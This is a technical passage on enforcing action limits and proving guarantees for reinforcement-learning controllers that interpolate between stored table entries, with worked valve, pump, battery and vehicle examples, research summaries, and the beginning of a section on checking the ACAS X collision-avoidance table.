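Interpolating between two allowed actions can give one that isn't allowed if the allowed set has a gap, and so isn't convex. For example, a pump may be required to stay off or run at 30% or more because it overheats at lower speeds. If the policy turns the pump off at one trained state and runs it at 40% at a neighbouring one, interpolating halfway between them gives 20%, which the pump cannot sustain.

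Suppose a vehicle meets an obstacle, and the policy has learned to steer 20° left at one trained state and 20° right at the next. Both actions avoid the obstacle, but their average is 0°, which steers the vehicle straight into it. A limiter that checks only the range of the steering gear would allow this command, because 0° is well within that range. The designer has to express the obstacle itself as a limit on the steering angle.

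The third failure occurs even though the allowed actions form an interval at every state. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) study simulated cars whose sideways acceleration must stay comfortable for passengers. At constant speed v, with wheelbase L and steering angle δ, that acceleration is v² tan δ / L, so the largest permitted angle is roughly proportional to 1/v². For an illustrative wheelbase of 3 m and acceleration limit of 2 m/s², the largest permitted angle is 3.4° at 10 m/s and 0.86° at 20 m/s. If the table stores these two angles, linear interpolation gives 2.15° at 15 m/s, where the largest permitted angle is 1.5°. The car's sideways acceleration would then be 2.8 m/s², 40% above the limit, although both stored angles were allowed at the speeds they were trained for.

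The permitted angle falls steeply at first as speed increases and then levels off, so linear interpolation between two points on that curve gives an angle above the limit. Training at more speeds reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The designer can also store angles with a margin below the limit, or apply the limit after interpolating.

### Clipping and projection

*Clipping* replaces a requested action outside the allowed interval with the nearest end of the interval:

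u_applied = min(max(u_requested, u_min), u_max).

For the valve at 20%, the interval is 15% to 25%, so the controller applies 25% instead of the requested 32.5%. The valve would reach 30% at the next step and 32.5% at the one after if the process stayed at 70 °C and 25 kW, but the process changes during those steps. On a clean heat exchanger, where a 40% opening removes 30 kW, the requested 32.5% would remove 24.4 kW and the applied 25% removes 18.75 kW. Applying 25% therefore leaves 6.25 kW unremoved during that step instead of about 0.6 kW, and the process warms faster than it would with the learned action.

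If the designer computed the openings for a valve that moves instantly, the evidence for the policy does not directly apply to a plant whose valve has a rate limit. A better policy would start opening the valve before the heat load rises. To learn this, the policy must be trained with the rate limit and have the valve position in its state.

The controller should apply the limit after averaging. If it first clipped each of the four stored openings to the interval, they would become 15%, 25%, 25% and 25%, with a weighted average of 21.25%. That opening is also allowed, but it is further from the requested one, and the valve would supply less cooling than it could.

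Clipping each action separately doesn't enforce a limit on their combination. If the two valves on the shared supply have requested openings of 80% and 50%, each is within its own range, but together they exceed the supply by 30 points. *Projection* finds the allowed action nearest to the requested one:

u_applied = argmin ‖ũ − u_requested‖², over all allowed ũ.

Here it lowers each valve's setting by 15 percentage points, to 65% and 35%. If one valve matters more for safety, the designer can give its deviation a larger weight in the distance, so that the other valve's setting changes more. Actions measured in different units always need such weights.

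When the allowed set is closed and convex, each request has exactly one nearest allowed action, and changing the request changes that action by at most the same amount. Neither property holds for the pump, because its allowed set has a gap between 0% and 30%. A request of 15% is equally far from both, and the command jumps from one to the other as the request passes 15%.

A designer can replace a complicated set of allowed actions with a simpler convex set inside it. In the driving study, acceleration and steering rate limit each other because both affect the sideways acceleration. At every step, Rothenhäusler and colleagues sample 17 steering rates, compute the allowed accelerations for each, and keep the largest suitable rectangle. The controller can then limit the two actions separately, but it can no longer use some combinations that were allowed.

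### Projection in the policy or in the environment

Projection makes training harder because many requests lead to the same applied action. With the valve at 20%, requests of 26%, 32.5% and 90% all move it to 25%. The plant responds identically, so the learning algorithm gets no information about which request was better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and compares two places for the projection.

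If the projection is part of the *environment*, the algorithm treats it as another unknown property of the plant and learns a score for each requested action. That score is flat beyond the limit. If the projection is part of the *policy*, the algorithm adjusts the policy according to how the applied action changes with the request. Beyond the limit, the applied action doesn't change in the direction of the projection, so that part of the adjustment is zero. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) describes the same effect for clipping under rate limits.

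Markgraf and colleagues prove that the placement makes no difference for a class of algorithms that choose actions at random from a learned distribution and learn one value per state. An interpolated table, however, always gives the same action in the same state. To study policies of this kind, they trained the algorithm TD3 on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The results table gives the average total reward in tests, where values closer to zero are better. For the improved versions, it shows the best of the settings tried.

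| Task | Environment, plain | Policy, plain | Environment, improved | Policy, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Plain projection in the environment did better than plain projection in the policy in three of the four tasks, and several training runs with projection in the policy failed to converge. The improved environment version reduces the reward in proportion to the squared distance between the requested and applied actions. The improved policy versions add a similar term to the training objective or learn the long-run penalty for interventions separately. In statistical tests, one of these policy versions always matched or beat the penalised environment version.

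The comparison favours the improved policy column, because it shows the best of eight variants while the environment column shows the best of only four. Placing the projection in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For a valve controller, projection in the environment is a more practical place to start, because it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. If the designer computes the table by optimisation from a model, the limits can go directly into the optimisation. Either way, the finished controller still needs a limiter, because interpolation can produce requests that never occurred in training.

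### Mapping the action into the feasible interval

A controller can also avoid requests outside the limits altogether. The policy outputs a normalised number a between −1 and 1, and the controller translates it into the interval that is allowed at that moment:

u = u_min + ½(a + 1)(u_max − u_min).

With the valve at 20%, a = −1 gives 15%, a = 0 gives 20% and a = 1 gives 25%. Normalised actions suit interpolation because every weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1. The controller can average the neighbours' normalised actions and then convert the result to a valve opening, which is allowed even if each neighbour had a different interval.

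The drawback is that the same number stands for different actions in different states. At a valve position of 2%, the interval runs from 0% to 7%, so a = 0 means opening the valve to 3.5% rather than leaving it where it is. The policy also has to learn its actions with the map in place, because a designer can't add the map to a finished table of ordinary openings. The request of 32.5% would become the point 32.5% of the way from 15% to 25%, which is 18.25%, and the valve would close when it should open.

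Rothenhäusler and colleagues compared clipping with such a map, using 7 acceleration commands and 13 steering-rate commands. At high speed, clipping reduced many of the steering commands to the same two extreme values. The map kept all of them distinct, and its middle command repeated the previous action whenever that was still allowed. Both versions of the policy received the previous action and the edges of the allowed rectangle as inputs, because without them the same observation and command could produce different motions. The mapped version kept comfort violations below 1% and navigated better than the clipped one.

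The map is harder to construct when limits apply to several actions at once. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) proposes an exact map that accounts for the shape of the allowed set. It also cites a method that learns the map for sets with gaps, such as the pump's.

*Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi, 2026) applies the interval map to batteries at solar power plants. When a cloud passes, the plant's output can fall faster than the grid operator permits, and the battery must make up the difference. Suppose a 100 kW plant delivered 60 kW to the grid a minute ago, its panels now produce 30 kW, and the limit is 10 kW per minute. The plant must deliver between 50 and 70 kW, so the battery must supply between 20 and 40 kW. If the battery's converter can handle only 35 kW, the interval shrinks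 to between 20 and 35 kW. The energy left in the battery can shrink it further.

The conventional controller in the study clips a request of zero to this interval, so it takes the action nearest to zero, here 20 kW. The learned policy can choose any action in the same interval, based on the last 30 minutes of solar output, the battery's charge and other measurements. Its training penalised high battery power, new power peaks and departures from half charge. Both controllers have the same limits, so any difference in their performance comes from how they choose actions within those limits.

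In simulations with measured output from three sites and a limit of 10% of rated power per minute, the learned policy needed 8.7% to 10.4% less peak battery power than the conventional controller. It also needed 47.5% to 62.6% less energy capacity, which reduced the estimated battery cost by 17.0% to 22.4%. The policy often began charging or discharging before the limit required it. At the one site where the researchers varied the limit, the policy needed more energy capacity than the conventional controller at 20% per minute (0.052 kWh per kilowatt of solar capacity against 0.045), because it kept charging or discharging early for ramps that no longer needed a response.

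These results come from test days drawn at random from the same months as the training days, and each simulated day started with the battery half charged. Tests across sites were less favourable. At the site with the most variable output, a policy trained there needed 0.14 kWh per kilowatt, while one trained at a site with steadier output needed 0.30 kWh. Omidi and colleagues can guarantee that an action from a non-empty interval respects the limits at that step, but not that it is a good choice in unfamiliar conditions.

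### Masking actions and choosing one neighbour

If the table stores scores for a few discrete actions, the controller can exclude, or *mask*, any that violate the limits and take the best of the rest. In the earlier example of a valve that vibrates near 40%, an opening of 30% had the best averaged score, with 50% close behind and 40% far below. From 45%, the valve can reach only 40% or 50% in one step, so the controller chooses 50%. Clipping the best-scoring opening, 30%, to the reachable range would have moved the valve to 40%.

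Srinivasa and Bhatia mask the chiller's forbidden load fractions in both training and use. Their learned policy met the full cooling demand with ten of eleven combinations of chiller and store, but they trained and tested it on the same year of data, so this is weak evidence about unvisited states. Masking in training can also distort interpolation, because the table holds only a starting value for any action that was forbidden at a trained state. If that value is zero and the learned scores are negative costs, the forbidden action looks like the best one. The controller should therefore exclude any action that lacks a learned score at one or more of the neighbouring states.

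When the allowed set has a gap, the controller can use the allowed action of the neighbour with the largest weight at the present state. This avoids mixing actions, but when two neighbours have nearly equal weights, sensor noise could switch the pump on and off repeatedly. Requiring a margin prevents this, for example by switching only when the other neighbour's weight exceeds 0.6. Around an obstacle, the controller should keep to the chosen side until the vehicle has passed.

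It is often better to choose the side of the gap with the greater combined weight and then average only the neighbours on that side. Suppose a pump can either be off or run at any speed from 30% to 100%, and three neighbours have it at 0%, 40% and 60%, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The weighted average of all three is 28%, just below the pump's minimum. The two neighbours with the pump running have a combined weight of 0.6, so the controller switches it on and averages only their speeds, which gives 46.7%. This average cannot break the limit, because it always falls between speeds that are allowed. It delivers more flow than the average of all three, so the designer has to check whether the process can take it.

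### What to log

At every step, the controller should record the state, the requested and applied actions, and any limit that made them differ. If the valve starts at 20% and the state doesn't change, the requested and applied openings differ by 7.5, 2.5 and 0 percentage points over the first three steps. Ramanujam and colleagues record such differences in their simulations and penalize them separately from the economic reward. On a real plant, the log should also include the measured valve position, because a sticking valve may not reach the applied opening.

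From these records, an engineer can compute the share of steps with limiting, the average size of the correction and the longest run of consecutive limited steps, and compare them with the same figures from the tests used to approve the policy. If the controller limited 2% of steps in testing and now limits 30%, the plant is receiving actions that the policy did not choose on nearly a third of steps, and the test results no longer describe its operation. Frequent rate limiting suggests that the load changes faster than in training. A valve that stays at the top of its range suggests a load or a fault beyond what the designers allowed for. Sorting the records by table cell shows whether the problem is confined to one region, where adding another trained state may fix it.

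A policy that needs few interventions can still control the system poorly. In the tests by Markgraf and colleagues, the strongest penalty reduced the average number of interventions on the quadrotor from 194 to 46 and improved the reward from −49.4 to −42.8. On the pendulum, where interventions were already rare, the same penalty eliminated them but worsened the reward from −11.5 to −45.5.

With a feasibility map, the difference between requested and applied action is always zero, so the log should instead record the width of the interval and how often the normalised action is close to −1 or 1. If the interval keeps narrowing, there may soon be no allowed action left, and the controller would then need its fallback.

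## What can be proved about states between and beyond the trained ones

A policy can respect every limit on its actions and still choose poor actions or, over many steps, drive the plant out of its safe range. Proofs can rule out some of these failures at states not visited in training, but only under assumptions about the plant or the policy. Some proofs assume only a limit on how quickly the right action changes from state to state, while others assume a linear plant.

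### How far the interpolated action can be from the right one

Let π* be the *target policy*, the one that training would find if it could cover every state, and suppose that the table stores its actions exactly. The Lipschitz constant L of π* is the most its action can change per unit of distance between two states. Each stored action π*(xᵢ) therefore differs from the right action π*(x) by at most L times the distance from xᵢ to x. Averaging with the interpolation weights gives

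|π(x) − π*(x)| ≤ L Σ wᵢ(x) ‖xᵢ − x‖.

In the valve's scaled coordinates, one grid step is 20 °C or 20 kW. At 40 kW, the stored opening rises from 30% to 80% over one step, so L is at least 50 points per step. At 70 °C and 25 kW, the weighted distance to the four trained states is 0.645 steps with multilinear weights, so the error bound is about 32 points with L = 50. The interpolated opening is 32.5%, so the right one could be anywhere from about 0% to 65%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

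The same assumption gives a better answer if the designer applies it to each trained state separately. The new state is 0.559 steps from 60 °C and 20 kW, where the right opening is 10%, so with L = 50 the right opening at the new state is at most 38.0%. It is also 0.901 steps from 80 °C and 40 kW, where the right opening is 80%, so the right opening at the new state is at least 34.9%. If L really is 50, the interpolated opening is between 2.4 and 5.5 points too small.

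The table shows only that L is at least 50, because the target policy may be steeper between the trained states. Even the interpolated surface has a slope of 64 points per step at its steepest corner. The range for the correct opening widens to 22–46% if L = 64, and to 0–66% if L = 100. An upper limit on L has to come from a model of the plant.

Errors in the stored actions are less of a problem. If each stored opening is wrong by at most 2 points, this adds at most 2 points to the error bound for the interpolated opening, because non-negative weights that sum to one cannot amplify an error.

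### A tighter bound for smooth policies

Over a short distance, a smooth policy is nearly linear. Weights that reproduce the state (Σwᵢxᵢ = x) handle the linear part without error, which leaves only the curvature. To see this, write each stored action as π*(x), plus the slope at x times the step from x to xᵢ, plus a remainder. The slope terms cancel in the average. If M is the most that the slope can change per unit of distance in any direction, each remainder is at most ½M‖xᵢ − x‖², and

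|π(x) − π*(x)| ≤ ½ M Σ wᵢ(x) ‖xᵢ − x‖².

At 70 °C and 25 kW, the weighted sum of squared distances is 0.4375. In the table, the effect of the load on the opening is 20 points larger at 80 °C than at 60 °C, so M is at least 20. If M is 20, the interpolated opening is within 4.4 points of the right one, and if M is 40, it is within 8.8. Halving the grid spacing divides this bound by four, but the Lipschitz bound only by two.

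The proof fails for inverse-distance weights because their slope terms do not cancel. It also fails where the policy has a kink. The best valve opening often has a kink where the valve becomes fully open, and the plant can cause another, for instance if the liquid boils at 72 °C. In a cell with a kink, only the Lipschitz bound applies.

### Beyond the trained states

At 90 °C and 40 kW, the nearest trained state is half a step away. If the controller holds the learned opening of 80% and L is 50, the right opening can be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

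Extrapolating beyond the trained states is riskier than interpolating between them. Let t be the position along the line through two trained states, with t = 0 at the first and t = 1 at the second. The error of the straight-line estimate is at most ½M|t(t − 1)|. This bound is M/8 halfway between the two states, 3M/8 at 90 °C (t = 1.5) and M at 100 °C (t = 2), which is eight times the worst case between them. At 90 °C, the stored actions have weights of −0.5 and 1.5, so errors in them can also double. These figures assume that M is the same outside the trained region as inside it, and training provides no evidence for that.

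Extrapolation can be exact if the policy is known to be *affine*, meaning linear plus a constant. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, prove this for an expert controller that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, applies the first action of the plan and then plans again. An observer sees some of the expert's states and actions and looks for a cost function that explains them. Many cost functions may fit, but all of them predict the expert's action correctly throughout the *affine hull* of the observed states. The affine hull is like the convex hull except that weights may be negative, so it extends without limit. For example, the affine hull of three states that do not lie on a line is the whole plane through them.

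Outside the affine hull, the prediction error is at most the distance to the hull times the difference between the inferred gain and the expert's gain. An observer can't calculate this bound without knowing the expert's gain, but can conclude that the error grows at most linearly with distance from the hull.

The setting is narrow, with a known linear plant, a quadratic cost, exact observations, an observer who knows the planning horizon, and no limits on the actions or the state. The valve table doesn't meet these conditions, since no affine policy passes through its four openings.

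Jin and colleagues also used eight observations of an expert that planned ten steps ahead to predict the actions of an expert that planned only four or two. A policy fitted directly to the observed actions had mean errors of 0.70 for four steps and 1.86 for two. Inferring the cost function and optimising it again reduced these errors to 0.16 and 0.38. A stored table of actions has the same limitation as the fitted policy, because it contains only the actions for the original problem and cannot be used to work out those for a new one.

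### Keeping the state within its limits

For a linear plant, interpolation can guarantee that the state stays within its limits at every future step. Suppose that the next state is Ax + Bu, and that the limits on the state form a *polytope* P, a convex region with flat sides and a finite number of corners v₁, …, vₙ. At each corner, the designer finds an allowed action uᵢ that keeps the next state in P. At any other state in P, the controller finds weights with x = Σwᵢvᵢ and applies u = Σwᵢuᵢ. Then

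Ax + Bu = Σwᵢ(Avᵢ + Buᵢ).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of points in the convex set P, so it is also in P. The same argument applies at every later step. If the allowed actions form a convex set, the interpolated action is allowed too. Control engineers call this method *vertex control*.

The valve's rectangle of trained states can serve as P. As before, each percentage point of valve opening removes 0.75 kW when the heat exchanger is clean. Suppose also that each kilowatt of unremoved heat warms the process by 0.2 °C per step, that the valve moves instantly and that the heat load stays between 20 kW and 40 kW. The table gives the temperature one step after starting from each corner of the rectangle, for a clean exchanger and for two levels of fouling.

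| Corner | Stored opening | Clean | Cooling reduced by a fifth | Cooling reduced by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C, 20 kW | 10% | 62.5 °C | 62.8 °C | 63.3 °C |
| 80 °C, 20 kW | 40% | 78.0 °C | 79.2 °C | 81.0 °C |
| 60 °C, 40 kW | 30% | 63.5 °C | 64.4 °C | 65.8 °C |
| 80 °C, 40 kW | 80% | 76.0 °C | 78.4 °C | 82.0 °C |

On the clean exchanger, all four results are between 60 °C and 80 °C, so the temperature never leaves that range from any starting point in the rectangle, although the designer has checked only four states. The check also succeeds when fouling reduces cooling by a fifth. Because the next temperature depends linearly on the amount of fouling, the proof covers every amount between none and that level, even if it changes from step to step. The two hot corners fail if fouling reduces cooling by more than a third.

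Jones and Morari apply this kind of averaging to *explicit model predictive control*. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead each time it acts, like the expert described by Jin and colleagues. The explicit form solves the planning problem in advance for a whole region of states. The exact solution can be too complicated to store, so they approximate the optimal cost by a function with flat facets and build a controller from it by barycentric interpolation. The controller is continuous, satisfies the limits and stabilises the plant, but it is not optimal. Its pieces can have more corners than a simplex, which makes the stored controller much simpler. According to *The double description method for the approximation of explicit MPC control laws*, the designer can choose how complex the approximation is and doesn't need to compute the exact solution first.

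### Where the proof for state limits fails

The proof requires the effect of an averaged action at an averaged state to equal the average of the separate effects, which isn't true of a nonlinear plant. Suppose a worn valve passes so little water at openings between 45% and 75% that it removes only 15 kW. None of the four stored openings is in that range, so the corner checks still succeed. But at 80 °C and 30 kW, the interpolated opening is 60%, which leaves 15 kW unremoved, and the temperature rises to 83 °C.

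With a margin at the corners, the guarantee still holds under mild nonlinearity. On the clean exchanger, the highest next temperature is 78 °C, 2 °C below the limit. An effect missing from the linear model cannot push the temperature over the limit if it changes the heat balance by less than 10 kW in one step. The worn valve changes it by 30 kW, so this margin does not cover it.

The valve's rate limit also invalidates the proof. If the process is at 80 °C with the valve at 40% and the load jumps from 20 kW to 40 kW, the table's output is 80%, but the valve can reach only 45%, then 50%, then 55%. The temperature peaks at about 81.8 °C before falling. With the valve position as a third state variable, the designer has to check the corners of a three-dimensional region.

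P cannot be a simple box. At 80 °C and 40 kW with the valve at 10%, the controller can open the valve only to 15%, and the next temperature is 85.8 °C under any policy. The designer must exclude such states from P, so the controller must start opening the valve earlier. For plants with many variables, finding a suitable P can take more work than finding the actions at its corners.

### Averaging two stable controllers

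A state that stays within its limits can still swing back and forth between them forever. Stability in the usual sense also requires disturbances to die out, and averaging controllers doesn't always preserve this. Suppose that a plant has two state variables, that each action sets the rate of change of one of them, and that the controller sets u = Kx, so that dx/dt = Kx. Here are two possible gain matrices and their average:

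K₁ = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]], K₂ = [[−1, 0], [10, −1]], ½(K₁ + K₂) = [[−1, 5], [5, −1]].

The eigenvalues of K₁ and K₂ are all −1, so every disturbance eventually dies out under either controller. Their average has eigenvalues −6 and +4. If both variables start at 1 under the average, they grow as e⁴ᵗ and reach about 55 after one unit of time.

With K₁, the second variable strongly affects the first, but the first has no effect on the second. With K₂, the reverse is true. The averaged controller has both effects at half strength, so a disturbance passes back and forth between the variables and grows, even though checking K₁ and K₂ separately would reveal no problem.

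The designer can rule this out by finding a single function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is now a positive definite matrix, that decreases over time under both controllers. Its rate of change is xᵀ(PK + KᵀP)x, which is linear in K, so V also decreases under every weighted average, even if the weights change quickly as the state moves. In the example, x₁² + x₂² is such a function if the coupling is less than 2 instead of 10. Above 2, the average is unstable, so no such function exists.

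A controller can respect its limits without being stable, and a method may guarantee only the first by design. *A multiresolution approximation method for fast explicit model predictive control* (Summers, Jones and colleagues) builds an interpolated controller that is continuous and feasible everywhere, but confirming its stability takes additional tests.

### How a small error grows

Even when every interpolated action is close to the right one, the errors can accumulate. Suppose that each step adds an error δ to the state and multiplies the existing error by an amplification factor a. After n steps, the error is

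δ(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = δ(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1) when a is not 1.

The table shows the total as a multiple of the error from a single step.

| Amplification per step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 1,164 |

If each step multiplies the accumulated error by 0.9 and then adds a new error of at most a fixed size, the total never exceeds ten times that size. If the factor is 1.1, the total can reach about 6 times that size after five steps and about 1,160 times after fifty.

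In the linear valve plant at a load of 30 kW, the opening rises by 2 points per degree. An excess of 1 °C therefore removes an additional 1.5 kW, which cools the process by 0.3 °C, so 0.7 °C of the excess remains and the amplification is 0.7. If the opening is always 5 points too small, the error adds 0.75 °C per step, and the process settles 2.5 °C too warm. Above 80 °C, a controller that holds the nearest learned opening no longer reacts to temperature, so the amplification becomes 1 and the same error would add 0.75 °C at every step indefinitely.

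Lipschitz constants alone give a much more pessimistic result. At 40 kW, the real amplification is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. A bound that uses only the sizes of the two effects must add them, giving 1 + 0.375 = 1.375, because it ignores that the valve works against the temperature. After 20 steps, the bound is about 1,550 times the error of one step, while the real figure is 2.7. A designer who knows the direction of the valve's effect should use it in the proof.

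### A lower bound on the total reward

*A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) shows how much a designer can guarantee without a model of the plant. It assumes that the plant is deterministic, that the number of actions is finite, and that the designer knows upper bounds L_f and L_ρ on the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the reward. The data are single recorded steps, each with a starting state xₜ, an action, a reward rₜ and an end state yₜ.

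To evaluate a planned sequence of T actions, the method joins recorded steps that used the same actions. One step usually doesn't begin exactly where the last one ended, so the method subtracts a penalty for each gap. The total reward from the initial state x is at least

Σₜ [rₜ − L_ρ(1 + L_f + … + L_f^(T−t−1)) ‖yₜ₋₁ − xₜ‖],

where t runs from 0 to T − 1 and y₋₁ = x. The sum in parentheses is the same as in the error growth formula, because a gap at step t can affect every later reward. The algorithm then finds the sequence of actions with the highest lower bound. The gap between the best bound and the true reward shrinks in proportion to the largest hole in the data, and if the holes are small enough, the chosen sequence is optimal.

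The researchers compared the cautious algorithm with fitted Q iteration, a standard algorithm that learned the scores with an ensemble of decision trees. A simulated robot had to reach a rewarding area on the far side of a puddle, where rewards were strongly negative. With recorded steps from an even grid of 203 by 203 positions, both algorithms took the robot round the puddle. When the researchers removed the steps recorded in the puddle, the cautious algorithm still took the robot round it, but fitted Q iteration drove the robot straight through.

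Fitted Q iteration treated the gap in the data as if it resembled its surroundings. An interpolated table does the same, and Fonteneau and colleagues expect methods based on averaging to fail in the same way. Records from a real plant often have this kind of gap because operators avoid dangerous states, so the missing data are those that would have lowered the scores.

However, the guarantee is numerically weak. Fonteneau and colleagues call the bound in the puddle test "rather conservative". If L_f is greater than 1, as for an unstable plant, the bound falls exponentially with the number of steps. Over 20 steps, the penalty per unit of the first gap is 57 times L_ρ for L_f = 1.1, and about a million times L_ρ for L_f = 2. Penalties stay small only where each recorded step ends close to where the next begins. The method also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, and Fonteneau and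 colleagues leave feedback for later work. For a valve controller, the method is more useful for comparing plans offline than for certifying a running system.

### How much data a guarantee needs

The bounds so far take the stored entries as given. If a controller has to learn its scores from a noisy plant, the amount of data needed for a guarantee grows very quickly with the number of state variables.

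*Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Shah and Xie, 2018) analyses a learner that stores scores for a grid of states and estimates the scores of other states as weighted averages of nearby entries. The learning converges because averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two sets of scores, and each round of learning multiplies that difference by at most the *discount factor* γ. This factor is the number less than 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay.

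For d state variables and a largest permitted score error ε, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε^(d+3) observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shah and Xie also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about 1/ε^(d+2) observations. The exponent d+2 arises because the grid needs about 1/ε^d entries to keep neighbours close enough, and each entry needs about 1/ε² observations to average out the noise.

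*Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Zhao and Lai, 2023) reaches this lower limit for the dependence on ε. Shah and Xie's learner discards its observations after each round, whereas Zhao and Lai's offline version keeps them all. With two state variables, halving the error then takes 16 times as much data instead of 32. With eight, it takes 1,024 times as much even with the offline version.

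Both results assume that rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state, and that the learner tries every action in every region. Shah and Xie show how the second assumption can fail, using a chain of states in which every step has an even chance of returning the system to the start. If the system otherwise advances by one state, reaching the thirtieth state takes about a billion steps on average. Rare combinations of conditions on a real plant, such as a high load with a low temperature, present a similar problem. A designer with a good simulator can start it in those states instead of waiting for them to occur.

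These are worst-case figures for the accuracy of scores learned without a model, so a particular controller may still perform well. They also show that guaranteeing accuracy everywhere for a plant with many variables requires more structure than gradual change.

### Starting states that training did not include

A linear plant has much more structure, but training can still leave part of its controller undetermined. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies controllers of the form u = Kx that must bring the state to zero. Training starts with K = 0 and repeatedly adjusts K to lower the cost from a few starting states. Because these states don't span the state space, infinitely many controllers minimise the training cost.

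The learned action is provably exactly zero at any state orthogonal to all the states the system visited in training. Suppose the next state is x + u, where x is the current state and u is the action, and training always starts from (1, 0). The controller learns to bring the first variable to zero but never acts on the second. If the system later starts from (0, 1), it stays there forever, although the action (0, −1) would bring it to zero in one step.

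A controller extrapolates better if the plant itself carries the state into new directions. Razin and colleagues construct a plant that moves a disturbance from one variable to the next at each step, so that a single starting state leads to all the others. With five variables and training runs of 50 steps, the error at unseen starting states is at most about 2% of the error of a controller that does not extrapolate at all. With runs of 5 steps, it is at most 64%.

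A theorem for randomly generated plants shows that the first training update improves performance at unseen starting states, but the guaranteed improvement is tiny, at most one part in 42,000 with ten variables and a horizon of two steps. The accompanying experiments also found extrapolation in nonlinear systems with neural network controllers, which is stronger evidence than the theorem that extrapolation occurs in typical cases.

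This agrees with the result of Jin and colleagues. In both settings, the data determine a linear controller only in the directions they cover. A designer should therefore look at all the states the training runs passed through, not just the starting states. For the valve, a hundred runs that all stay near 20 kW give little information about how the opening should change with load.

### Why safe controllers can be harder to generalise

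In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) present evidence that safety requirements can make a controller harder to learn from examples. They study new tasks rather than new states. A new task might be a new target position for a quadcopter, where the learner has to work out the right controller from those it learned for other targets. For each kind of plant, they trained one learner to imitate a teacher that accounted for safety and another to imitate a teacher that ignored it, then measured how far each learner's actions were from its own teacher's.

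| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, limited data | Prepares for disturbances | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear plant, limited data | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Language model doing office tasks | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
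| Language model doing office tasks | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The errors can be compared only within a setting. In each setting, the learners did about equally well on the training tasks, but those that imitated the safe teacher made much larger errors on new tasks. The errors measure how closely the learners imitated their teachers, so they don't show how often a quadcopter entered a forbidden region.

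Slutzky and colleagues attribute the difference to the Lipschitz constant of the map from task to controller. For linear plants, they prove a lower bound on the ratio of this constant with a safety requirement to the constant without one. The bound can be arbitrarily high. Let a be the largest factor by which the uncontrolled plant can multiply the size of the state in one step. In the simplest case, where the strength of the input and the cost of acting are both 1, the ratio is at least 1/(6a), and the theorem requires a to be below about 0.26. This bound exceeds 1, and so proves that the safety requirement increases the constant, only when a is below 1/6, which means that disturbances die out very quickly without control. In numerical estimates, the constant was consistently larger with the safety requirement, including for plants that do not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

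The result applies most directly to a table with the task as one of its coordinates, such as a valve table that also stores openings for several target temperatures. The error bound for interpolation is proportional to L, so if a safety requirement doubles L, the target temperatures must be twice as close together to keep the same bound. A similar effect can occur across states. If the valve must go from 40% to fully open within the last 2 °C before a temperature limit, the policy's slope there is 30 percentage points per degree, twelve times the steepest slope along the edges of the present table. This is another reason to refine the grid near the limit, where errors also do more harm.

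## How the interpolated table of the ACAS X aircraft collision avoidance system was checked

ACAS X is a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led its development as a successor to TCAS, which large passenger aircraft already carry. Like the valve controller, ACAS X interpolates between states in a table of answers that a computer worked out in advance. In 2015, researchers compared the table's advice at about 650 billion grid points with a mathematical proof about how aircraft move. They found billions of questionable entries, one of which led to a design change, but they did not check the states between the grid points.

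### From a model of two aircraft to an instruction

The aircraft carrying ACAS X is the *ownship*, and the one it might hit is the *intruder*. The system has 16 vertical instructions, called *advisories*, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" and "do not climb". Another output, "clear of conflict", means the pilot need not act. The system is meant to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which the two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

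The scores in the table come from a model, not from flight data. The model gives the probabilities that the two aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. A near mid-air collision has a large negative reward. An advisory has a small negative one, because unnecessary advisories disturb pilots. The computer finds the scores by *dynamic programming*, which works out the value of an action from the values of the states it can lead to. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation for tables of this kind. The score Q(s, a) of advisory a in state s starts at zero, and the computer repeatedly replaces it with

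R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Here R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and T is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over all next states, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in s′.

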